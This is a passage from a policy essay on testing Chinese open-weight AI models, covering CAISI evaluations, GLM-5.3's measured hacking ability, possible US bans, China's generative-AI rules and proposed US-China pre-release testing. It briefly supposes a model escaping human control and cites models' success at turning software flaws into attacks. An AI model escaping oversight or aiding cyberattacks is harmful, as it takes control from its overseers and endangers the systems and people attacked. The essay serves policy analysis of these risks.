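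These evaluations can correct a developer's claims. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly level with current American models, but that CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. Businesses can use such results to choose a model, governments can use them to decide what their agencies may run, and software companies can learn from them which attacks to prepare for.

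The warning about GLM-5.3 was mixed. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking but estimated that it trailed the leading American models by about four months. Fasano and colleagues found that it turned software flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The Straits Times reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The committees concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in hacking. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relied partly on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model that was by then five months old. GLM-5.3 still trailed newer American models.

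Congress could also forbid American hosts to offer any model that failed an American test, wherever it was made. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report from summer 2026 that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all Chinese ones. According to Axios, officials had also considered sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of training on American models' answers. Those sanctions would punish a company for how it made its model, so they would not stop a developer with a clean record from publishing a dangerous one.

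The threat of losing American customers might persuade a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing early. The threat would be weaker than it looks, because Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing. It would put more pressure on Moonshot, which wants a contract with the companies that host its models.

### What China requires of its own developers

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so uploading weights for foreigners to download does not in itself appear to require an assessment. Webster describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for services hosted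 in China, especially on political censorship, but a model that meets censorship requirements can still write working attack code.

The Chinese government could stop a release. Webster infers from the release of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen, might change their minds. They might then require filtered training data or stronger refusals before resorting to a ban on open weights. They may also believe that American developers, who are ahead, will encounter any new danger first, which would give China time to react.

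Several Chinese scholars want firmer limits. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models important to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar publication of any weights that could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, the condition about computer flaws would have kept GLM-5.3 private, and probably every strong programming model too.

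None of this was law by August, but the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which suggests they wanted to protect Chinese technology at least as much as to prevent misuse. A limit with that aim might keep a commercially valuable model private while allowing the release of a dangerous but unremarkable one. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for security and control.

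Releases since then suggest the policy had not tightened much. In mid-August, Webster asked whether officials would accept a Chinese open-weight model with abilities like Mythos's. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Testing in talks between the United States and China

Only Beijing can block a Chinese release, so an American test would achieve most if Chinese officials were willing to act on the results. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and points out that the two countries' police already work together against online scams. Amodei is most hopeful about biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too. Hacking tests would be harder to share, because both governments use hacking for espionage and sharing the tests would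 reveal what they consider dangerous.

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on testing models before release. The channel would help after an escape or an attack, but by then the weights might be public.

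A modest first agreement could require each government to run the same biology test on its own developers' strongest models before release and tell the other the result. Neither would have to hand over unreleased weights. Once an open-weight model was released, the other government could check the reported result by downloading the model and repeating the test. This would be too late to stop that release, but a government that had reported a false score would risk being caught within weeks. Results for closed models would be harder to verify, because an outsider can test only the version that the company chooses to offer, with its safeguards on.
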